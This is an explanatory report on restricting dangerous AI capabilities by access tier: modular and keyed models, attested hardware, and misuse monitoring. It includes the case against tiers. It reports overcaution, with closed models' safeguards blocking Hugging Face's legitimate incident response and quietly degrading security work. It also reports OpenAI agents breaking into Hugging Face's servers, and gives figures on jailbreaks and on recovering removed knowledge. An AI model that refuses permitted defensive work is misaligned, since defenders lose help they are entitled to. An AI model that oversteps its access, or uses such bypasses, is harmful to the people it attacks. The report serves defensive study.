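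Missing labels matter because nobody can sort a corpus of web pages perfectly. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Data filtering and the adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, including any virology in it, and both scored 0.85 on the removed domains. GRAM scored 0.60, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). It had trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, and the team thinks a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from further virology papers. Shilov and colleagues had also found that unlabelled text from their target domain mostly changed the reserved weights.

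The last experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As model size increased, the restricted version fell further behind the ordinary one in the removed domains and resisted fine-tuning better. A small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from other text, while a large one learns more that is specific to virology, so removing the virology data affects it more.

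Part of the gain in resistance comes from the design of the test. The attack used the same 512 sequences at every model size. Based on the team's data figures, those sequences amount to about 22 percent of a restricted domain's training text for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest, so the attack was relatively weaker against the larger models. The team also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was anomalous because the team had changed part of the training procedure.

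### What the experiments leave open

Roland and colleagues say their recovery test represents a limited adversary, and they expect someone with much more data or computing power to achieve partial recovery even from filtered models. Half a million tokens is roughly the length of four novels, and the virology papers came from a public repository, so a real attacker who had the weights could easily collect more. The experiments support the claim that GRAM is about as hard to reverse as filtering, but they don't show that either would stop a well-equipped laboratory.

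The researchers also measured only how well the models predict text, which usually tracks ability but doesn't show whether a person could get useful help with a pathogen or an exploit. The models had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and nobody knows whether that training would preserve the separation. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, calls the results preliminary. It hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

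Tiered access is also difficult because each module covers a subject, while access decisions often depend on the task. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, so turning it off for the public would also weaken the model's help with home networks and ordinary programming. Developers could not use it to allow "explain a published flaw" while blocking "write a working exploit", as the table in the first section requires, because both draw on the same literature. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate capabilities that overlap this much. Virology is better suited to this approach, because most people never need advanced help with it.

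A model might also regain what the developer left out. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem for models that keep learning after release and can work out missing knowledge for themselves. An agent with web access could already read virology papers whose content is missing from its weights. Looking up the material is slower than knowing it, and a filter could check for such searches, but the provider would then depend on the filter again.

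### A secret key for open weights

GRAM assumes that the provider runs the model or deletes the dangerous modules before releasing it. Tiered Language Models are designed to keep both tiers in weights that anyone can download. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train a model whose weights work in two arrangements. As released, it is an ordinary public model. Authorised users also have a secret key that lists which small groups of weights to swap. Making those swaps gives the model additional abilities. The key affects about 5 percent of the weights.

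Shuffling the weights of a finished model would only break it, so both arrangements have to be part of training from the start. In the first stage, the model learns from ordinary text in each arrangement. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which pushes the public model to rely on the fixed ones. In the second stage, the developer freezes the fixed weights and trains the movable ones on private data with the key applied, minimising

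private loss + *β* × change in the public model's predictions

A larger *β* protects the public model more strongly. If the keyed arrangement is used in only one training step in 20, the first stage uses about 5 percent more computing than usual.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, and the larger one learned Spanish and how to follow instructions. The smaller model recalled every biography with the key and none without it. The public version of the larger model made no progress in Spanish. In a comparison of instruction-following, it won about 15 percent of the time, against more than 85 percent with the key.

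They then tested whether someone without the key could extract the biographies. Fine-tuning the public model on half of them recovered none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A partial key also recovered almost nothing until more than 90 percent of it was correct. These results are encouraging for memorised facts. But the biographies were invented, so knowing 200 of them gives no clue to the rest, whereas 200 examples of a skill can teach much of it. The team didn't run these extraction tests on Spanish or instruction-following, which are closer to exploit writing. They also acknowledge having no cryptographic proof of security, and that training leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

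The method can support more than two tiers, but each tier includes everything in the tiers below it. In a test with three keys, the first unlocked German, the second added Turkish and the third added Spanish. This suits an organisation that ranks its users from least to most trusted, but it works poorly for the penetration tester and the vaccine researcher, since neither should have everything the other has.

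### Lowering privilege one level at a time

Rauba and colleagues weaken a model by degrees. Their Least-Privilege Language Models have the monitor, allocator and enforcer from the first section. Once the allocator has chosen a privilege level *g*, the enforcer uses only part of a large table of weights, *W*, which the team has split into a sum of simple pieces:

*W*(*g*) = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece *g*

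At level 100 the model uses the first 100 pieces, and at level 200 it uses those and the next 100. Each level therefore includes everything available at lower levels, and the provider can restore the full model at any time. Each step of the extra training uses the full level and one random lower level, so that the weaker versions still work properly.

When checking whether brackets match, a billion-parameter model lost accuracy on hard cases first and still solved easy ones at moderate levels. In a smaller model, reducing the level only in selected parts lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, without measurably hurting performance in the other subjects tested.

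The allocators they tried were better suited to minimizing the use of privilege than to withholding dangerous capabilities. The one that used the least privilege started low and raised the level when the model was uncertain. That works for bracket problems, but a criminal asking for help with a difficult exploit would be making the kind of request that raises the level. A provider would also need to cap each user's privilege, based on information about the user that the bracket problems don't contain.

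### Combining restrictions

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes a system that gives each user such a ceiling. It uses the same sum of pieces as the least-privilege paper, which Vanagas also worked on, but sets the level separately at 84 points in the model. With ten levels at each point, there are 10⁸⁴ possible configurations. A search finds a configuration that suppresses a given domain with little effect on the rest, and this configuration becomes a profile. A gateway connects each user to a profile, and an enforcer applies it as the model runs.

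The subtitle of their paper, "Security Composes, Utility Does Not", concerns users under more than one restriction. If one profile suppresses biology and another suppresses chemistry, a user barred from both gets the lower of the two settings at every point. Security composes if adding the chemistry restriction doesn't restore access to biology. Utility fails to compose if two profiles that are harmless separately make the model less useful when combined.

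Suppose, for example, that the model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 1, and that each profile reduces the margin by 0.6. With either profile alone, a margin of 0.4 remains and the answer is still right. With both, the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If every question in a test behaves this way, either profile alone leaves the score unchanged, but using both reduces it to zero. Therefore, no formula based only on the separate losses can give a useful limit on the combined loss.

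The proof that security composes assumes that weakening the model never makes it better at the forbidden subject. Vanagas and colleagues found that 383 of the 2,016 changes they measured violated this assumption, raising accuracy by as much as 4.3 percentage points. They therefore had to test whether security composes in practice. They split each benchmark in half, searched for profiles on one half, and looked at the other only once, at the end. The main results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects.

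| Subject | Full model's score above guessing, held-out half | Points removed, search half | Points removed, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.1 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 22.8 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 16.6 | 3.4 | −1.0 |

The profiles had much less effect on questions that were not used in the search, and the cybersecurity profile had no effect. No cybersecurity profile stayed within the team's limit on damage to the model's general fluency. On a second model, the chemistry profile slightly improved answers to held-out chemistry questions.

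Combined restrictions held up better on held-out questions than on the search half. Adding a restriction weakened the original suppression in 102 of 180 comparisons on the search half, but in only 35 on the held-out questions, where no combination weakened it by more than 2.4 points. Combining restrictions did harm performance in other subjects. On the second model, no single profile lowered scores by more than 1.6 points in a group of unrelated subjects such as philosophy and law, but all three together lowered them by about 17.

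Combining the restrictions preserved their security, but they provided little to begin with. A user under the biology restriction still kept about nine tenths of the model's advantage over guessing. The held-out test exposed this weakness. It also led the team to withdraw a method for detecting profiles that hide knowledge instead of removing it, which had a correlation of 0.88 on the search half but failed on the held-out half.

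### What still has to be guarded

None of these methods can determine who should have help with virology. A provider still needs software outside the model to look up the user and choose a profile. Someone who steals the penetration tester's password gets her profile, whether the limit is a filter or a missing module. Two users with different restrictions can also pool their answers, so in each domain both effectively have the access of whichever user is less restricted there.

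The methods differ more in what happens when a file leaks.

| Method | What has to be protected | Cost of one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Each vetted model, and the software that sends users to the right one | The capabilities of the leaked model only |
| Unlearning | The original model, and the unlearned copy from anyone able to fine-tune it | Everything from the original; most of the removed knowledge from the copy, after fine-tuning |
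| GRAM | The module files, and the software that turns them on | Every domain whose module leaks along with the core |
| Tiered Language Models | The secret key for each tier | That tier's abilities in every downloaded copy |
| Least-Privilege Language Models | The full weights, and the allocator that sets the level | The full model |
| Capability-Gated Language Models | The full weights, and the gateway that assigns profiles | The full model |

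A thief who copied a complete GRAM model could turn on every module without retraining anything. But the modules are separate and fairly small, at about 49 million parameters each in the 800-million-parameter experiment, so a provider could keep them off the servers that handle public requests. A theft from one of those servers would then yield only the core. Least-privilege and capability-gated models can't be divided this way because they use the same weights for the lowest and highest tiers. Vanagas and colleagues therefore limit their claims to users who can send requests but can't access the weights.

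Tiered Language Models have the opposite problem. The weights are public from the beginning, so the limits depend on the secrecy of a key that every authorised user of a tier must have. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to send by email. If one customer passed it on, the developer could not recall the copies of the model already downloaded. The developer also could not change the key for those copies, because a new key requires training a new model from scratch. Hardware that releases the key only to approved code could prevent customers from obtaining it, but the tier would then be only as secure as that hardware.

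## The case for enforcement by attested hardware

A customer who holds the key to a restricted model can give that key to others. Supporters of attested hardware would instead send the key to a machine, and only after the machine's chips have confirmed which software it is running. They want limits that hold, and that others can check, even when one party distrusts the machine's operator.

Filters and GRAM's modules don't meet that standard by themselves, because whoever controls the server can switch a filter off or a module on. This matters less while the developer runs its own servers. But some customers now insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Once the weights are on a customer's machines, the developer has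 a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

Customers have their own reasons for distrust. A hospital may not want an AI developer to read its patient records, and both may distrust the cloud company whose machines they use. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, the developer wants to hide the model's weights from the other two parties, the customer wants to do the same with its data, and the cloud company wants to assure them both that it can see neither.

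Ordinary encryption can't give them this, because a computer has to decrypt the weights and the prompt before it can calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, but it is very slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a system for private AI services, reports a speed of about 0.2 tokens per second for one such method. At that speed, an answer of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, would take more than ten minutes. The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights and the prompt in a part of the machine that the machine's operator can't look into.

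### How a machine shows what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's operator. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code is running in the TEE, and someone elsewhere can check it. A developer who has sent encrypted weights to a customer's server must also get the decryption key to that server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a procedure for this that other systems broadly share.

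Attested hardware first isolates the software it protects. The processor reserves memory for one program, or for a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and encrypts that memory with keys that the processor manages. Administrators who inspect the memory from outside see only scrambled data. The hardware also disables debugging tools, which could reveal or alter what the program is doing.

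As the code loads, the hardware measures it by computing a hash, a short value that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program produces a different hash. A verifier, run by the developer or someone the developer trusts, then sends the server a nonce, a random number used only once. The server's reply must include the nonce, so the customer can't record a good reply, change the software and resend the old reply.

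The hardware produces a report containing the measurement, the nonce and details of its own firmware. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer's certificates link to a genuine chip. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value the developer approved. It rejects the report if the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is turned off. If the report passes, the service that holds the decryption key, called a key broker, sends it to the server over an encrypted channel. The server can then decrypt the weights inside the protected memory.

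That channel needs a check of its own. A genuine report shows that an approved TEE exists, but an operator might forward the report and supply a different encryption key, so that the secret came to the operator. In OpenPcc, the TEE therefore creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and has the public one tied to the signed report:

value in the report = hash(nonce, public key)

The client repeats this calculation with the public key it received and refuses to connect if the two values differ.

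Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA's H100 can encrypt its traffic with the main processor and sign a report about itself. Support elsewhere is uneven. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports, based on a workshop in October 2025, that Google's own AI chips did not yet have this protection. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft from a US research non-profit, notes that customers of managed cloud services can still check a GPU only through a service run by the chip's vendor. That service is then part of the trusted computing base, along with the chip.

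Even with better chips, an access tier would need software to look up the user, and the chip's function is to attest to that software.

### Releasing a restricted model to one customer

Suppose the penetration tester works for a firm that has qualified for a high cyber tier. The firm wants to run the restricted model on its own server because its clients won't let their data leave the building. NVIDIA's procedure already requires the broker to confirm both the requester's identity and the state of the machine.

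The developer builds one software image that contains the operating system, the program that runs the model, the filter for this tier, and the code that passes every prompt and answer through the filter. It records the image's hash, encrypts the weights, and gives the broker the decryption key with a rule:

release the key if the report is genuine and fresh, **and** the measurement equals the approved hash, **and** the tier credential is valid

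The developer signs the credential, which states the firm's name, its tier and an expiry date. The credential should also identify the specific server, or another firm could use a copy.

| What the firm does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Starts the approved image with a valid credential | The broker releases the key, and the model runs behind the filter |
| Removes or edits the filter | The measurement changes, and the broker withholds the key |
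| Copies the weights to an ordinary server | That server cannot produce a valid report, so the weights stay encrypted |
| Lets its credential expire | The broker refuses the next request for the key |
| Asks for an exploit to use on a company that never hired it | The hardware does nothing, and only the filter might object |

With attested hardware, the firm can't obtain a working model without the approved filter in front of it. This helps the filter meet two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, that it always run and that nobody can tamper with it. It doesn't make the filter easier to analyse.

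The broker decides for the whole server, usually when the server starts. If the firm's analysts and penetration testers belong to different tiers, the measured software must also check each person's credential on each request. Alternatively, the developer could encrypt parts of the model under separate keys. GRAM's modules would suit this arrangement. Every approved server could receive the key to the core, but only a server with the higher credential would receive the key to the cybersecurity module. A flaw in the filter could not expose a module the server had never decrypted.

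*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system with a similar division, though for commercial secrets instead of access tiers. Anyone may have the base model, but the LoRA adapter that specialises it stays encrypted until its owner checks the TEE and releases the key. The client independently checks the same TEE before sending a prompt. On real Intel hardware, the system rejected altered programs and altered start-up settings before either side released its secret.

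The protected service gave identical output to a plain version in all 400 test dialogues and took about 1 percent longer. Both versions ran inside the TEE, so the 1 percent does not include any time added by the TEE itself. The tests ran on the main processor, without a GPU.

The hash of an image covers what the image contains at the start, but a filter's weights may sit in a separate file that loads later. An operator who controls the storage could replace that file after the software had checked it. Li and colleagues prevent this by loading the same bytes that passed the check. Their strict policy accepts only machines with current security updates. It would have rejected the cloud platform they used, which reported itself as out of date, so they relaxed the policy for the experiments. The client in OpenPcc also accepts out-of-date machines.

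Attestation also makes the filter harder to update. A provider that runs its own servers can adjust a classifier in an afternoon. On the firm's server, any change to the filter produces a new hash, which the developer must approve before the firm installs the new image and restarts. Until the developer withdraws the old hash, the firm can keep using the old filter, which it may prefer if that filter blocks less. Even withdrawing the hash has no immediate effect on a server that has already decrypted the weights, unless the software must regularly renew its permission from the broker.

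### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released an open standard for this kind of key release in September 2026. In the Weight Custody Manifest, a developer signs the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model. Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data, but this standard "protects the model from the customer", according to Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

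The exchange follows the steps described above, with the key broker issuing the nonce. The developer can require evidence from the GPU as well as the processor. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only this launch of the software can read it. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

For the penetration testing firm, the developer could approve only a measurement of software that includes the tier's filter. The exchange Help Net Security describes covers only machines and software, so either the broker would need an additional rule to check the firm's credential or the measured software would need to check it.

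OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and separately on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are the relevant evidence for an access tier, but they rest on the company's account. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Consistent builds help others check that they have the right software, but don't show that it is secure.

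The public materials test much less. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the server's software as one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite contains 91 checks at four levels, all using synthetic certificates, and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing these checks shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a developer would still have to test a customer's actual machine before sending that customer a dangerous model.

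Testing the protocol cannot show whether the chip's signing key is still secret. If somebody has extracted the key, the broker will accept false reports as genuine. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and a customer that keeps the server in its own building has plenty of opportunity to try one.

### When the provider cannot read the prompts

The same hardware can protect customers from a provider that hosts the model. The customer's software checks the report, then encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The provider's filter has to move into the TEE, because a filter outside it would receive only encrypted text.

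OpenPcc shows that this does not have to be slow. Its prototype ran Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model, on a server with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. A full attestation took about two seconds, but the client could reuse the result for minutes at a time. The protections increased the typical wait for the first token by 6.7 percent and made the model produce tokens about 4 percent more slowly. The largest increase in waiting time was 29 percent, for a single short prompt. The largest commercial models run across many GPUs, whose connections also need protection. OpenPcc tested only one GPU, so it did not measure how much protecting those connections would slow the service, and the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover them.

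A customer also needs a reason to believe the report. OpenPcc argues that the company running a service should not also vouch for its hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers some requests from Apple's devices, relies on Apple's own chips and certificates. With commercial TEEs, a separate company such as Intel or NVIDIA vouches for the hardware. OpenPcc's comparison of existing services is not entirely consistent on this point, since the text criticises Google but the table gives it full marks. Still, the principle is sound for anyone who worries about a dishonest provider.

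The hash means little to a customer who cannot connect it to source code. Apple publishes the software images it runs for outsiders to inspect, but it releases too little source code for anyone to rebuild an image and compare hashes. According to *OpenPcc*, Google and Anthropic publish neither programs nor source code for their designs. The penetration testing firm would face the same difficulty with a sealed image on its own server. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model's provider among the dangers that the hardware does not prevent. The firm might therefore ask for an independent audit or block the server's access to the internet. The developer can check its filter more easily because it built the image and knows what the hash stands for.

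Pattern Labs and Anthropic would go further for models with dangerous abilities, perhaps hiding the weights from the start of training, even from the developer's staff. They cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing for such models where it is available. The TEE would create and keep the encryption key and run only code that auditors had examined for ways to leak the weights. If the hardware is secure, this would stop one of the attackers from the first section, the employee who copies the weights.

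### Watching for misuse without keeping the data

Sealing the prompts makes it harder to notice misuse. A filter that reads one request at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, the user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be routine research, but together they may point to an attack.

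A system can connect the two conversations only if some information from the first is still available when the second arrives. A provider that offers zero data retention cannot keep that information, because it promises to keep no prompts or responses after processing a request. Many of the organisations that would benefit most from cyber models are hospitals and banks, which often need this promise to meet their legal duties. A provider that drops the promise may therefore lose the defenders its access programme is meant to help.

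Anthropic at first required 30 days' retention of traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it launched in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It considered the rule essential for stopping attacks that span several requests, though it wrote in a risk report that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. This argument is particularly strong where access is tiered, because a criminal using a vetted firm's password can be distinguished from the firm only by his behaviour.

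OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff can decide on that basis whether to act against the customer, but they see the content only if the customer chooses to share it, for instance in an appeal.

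Anthropic moved in the same direction on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Eligible customers have zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the system is ready for them.

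The two designs would treat a dishonest customer differently. A bank that receives a flag can investigate a rogue employee or a stolen password, and may do it better than Anthropic could. But if a penetration testing firm is selling exploits to criminals, a flag sent to the firm warns the culprits. Anthropic's announcement does not mention a separate signal to Anthropic itself. OpenAI does receive a signal, but it gives a category and a severity, which can't show whether a flagged exploit was within the tester's contract. Because an honest tester's work looks like an attack, she may have to reveal a client's confidential material to clear her name.

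Customers who store the records might also delete or alter the incriminating ones, and neither company's announcement explains how its system would detect missing records.

Even when customers hold the keys, the automated system has to read the decrypted content somewhere to check it, and others may be able to read it there. Neither announcement says that this happens in a TEE or that customers can attest the software. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations.

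OpenAI does claim attestation for a companion product, Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of business customers had begun a pilot. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the model processes their prompts in isolated hardware that OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", whose security others can verify independently. The product is still in alpha, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. A Russian-language report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, adds that Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September and that Anthropic has opened a beta version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

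| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who receives a flag | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's word |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer | Its own storage and keys, and Anthropic's word about the automated review |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Its own storage or keys, and OpenAI's word about the automated review |
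| Private Inference | Nobody outside the isolated hardware can read it during processing | Depends on Private Safety Processing | Attestation of the hardware and software that process the request |

Attestation could also cover the misuse detector. A provider could run the detector in a TEE with software that can send out only a category and a severity. The customer could confirm that it sends out nothing else, and the provider could confirm that the customer had not removed it. Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong guardrails without routine access by staff. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. During an incident, for example, the provider's investigators would want to read the content that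 the system is designed to keep from them.

### A proof that the filter ran

Attestation can also accompany each answer, so the recipient can check whether a filter was in use. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) designed this for people who use an AI agent built by someone else. The developer may say that the agent runs behind a guardrail, a filter on what it says and does, but users cannot otherwise check this.

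In their system, the developer puts a public guardrail and a wrapper program into a TEE, which measures both. The developer then loads the private agent, and the wrapper passes everything that goes in or out of the agent through the guardrail. With each answer, the hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and

commitment = hash(prompt, answer)

A user who has the guardrail's source code can compute the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the report. The commitment shows that the report belongs to this answer and not to a different, harmless one.

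Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating, and the checks caught all of them. They detected changed guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, and altered reports and altered answers in 100 of 100 trials each. Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower, and signing a report took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE had to keep the guardrail's entire software environment in memory, but the price was still only 19 cents an hour.

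A provider of cyber models could require such proofs from partners that build products on its models. It would then count an answer as filtered only if it came with a valid proof, rather than taking the partner's word that customers' requests go through the agreed filter. The proof would show that the filter ran, but not that its classification was correct. In the experiments, a content filter called Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and the 46 percent it missed would also have come with valid proofs.

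The proof also covered only part of the filter. Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, and the software in the TEE sent it each text and acted on the reply. The report could therefore confirm that the software made the request, but the user had to trust the outside company to run the right model. The user also had to trust Amazon, which operated the TEE and vouched for it. An agent that could run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only text, such as instructions to a model, after the measurement.

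Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. One reason is that users can check the guardrail only if its code is public, and a dishonest developer can then keep testing against it until something gets through. A provider that wanted to keep its cyber filter secret could show the code to an auditor and publish only the hash. Users would then depend on the auditor's judgement, but Jin and colleagues designed their system for settings where no auditor has everyone's trust.

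## The case against access tiers

Even a limit that nobody can evade may do more harm than good. Critics of access tiers argue that the limits mostly slow honest defenders, because attackers can download a model without them. They add that any head start the tiers provide is short, and that whoever grants access gains power over everyone who needs it.

### Defenders who meet a refusal

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to investigate, but their safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

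The case is a good argument against safeguards that treat all customers alike, but a weaker one against tiers, because Anthropic's Defense Access now permits this kind of work. However, Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which may be too long for a company under attack, so the tier mainly helps organisations that applied before they needed it.

In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Mohan Pedhapati, Harsh Jaiswal and Rahul Maini of the security firm Hacktron complain about limits they can't see. When Fable refuses all security work, they at least know to use something else. They find it worse when a model quietly stops doing a job well, and they report that an older version sometimes does better than its successor. Their complaint would also apply to some of the limits described earlier that are built into the model, which give less privileged users a weaker model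 without necessarily telling them.

Researchers who wanted to reduce their dependence on closed models ran eight models on the code of Fider, a small web application, and counted how many of 15 known flaws each one rediscovered. The best closed models found the most, though by what the researchers call a narrow margin. The test was limited to one small application and did not cover writing exploits.

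Complaints about Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, are harder to trace to named people. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some unnamed security researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own figures make the complaint believable. Under Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2 percent of advanced requests. These requests covered work that penetration testers do every week. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* gives chaining exploits together and getting past a login as examples.

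Attackers, meanwhile, face few obstacles. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells the competing Claude models, but few people dispute that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

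The inequality from the case for vetting, under which a provider should answer when the odds of harm are below *B*/*H*, shows what the critics still have to prove. Suppose that with an open-weight model a criminal could do a share *a* of the harm *H* anyway, and an honest user could get a share *b* of the benefit *B*. The provider's decision affects only the remainder, so it should answer when

*p*/(1 − *p*) < (1 − *b*)*B* / (1 − *a*)*H*

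In the earlier example, the harm was 100 times the benefit and the odds were 1 to 49, so the provider had to refuse. If open-weight models give criminals 60 percent of what they want and honest users nothing, the threshold rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40, and the provider should answer everyone. If both groups get 60 percent, the threshold is 1 in 100 again. Open-weight models alone therefore don't defeat the case for tiers. Critics also have to show that these models give criminals a larger share of what they want than they give honest users.

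Some evidence supports that. The US Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, on government-issued devices. A bill in Congress would bar models tied to foreign adversaries from all federal agencies, according to R&D World (2026). Criminals have no such rules to follow, but neither do many private defenders. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model when the closed ones refused.

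Some people conclude that open models help defenders more. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They were opposing a ban on open weights, though, which is different from asking closed developers to drop their tiers. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

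### How long the head start lasts

The length of the defenders' head start depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The lag for each day is the time since the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

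Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. They also warn that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that people often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which may degrade an open model's performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

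None of this measures cyber skill specifically. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026 with two kinds of test, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

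In the second test, models had to attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best even at its release.

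AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has only a few such networks. These networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, and a model may stall on them because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so the test provides the least evidence about the abilities that tiers exist to restrict.

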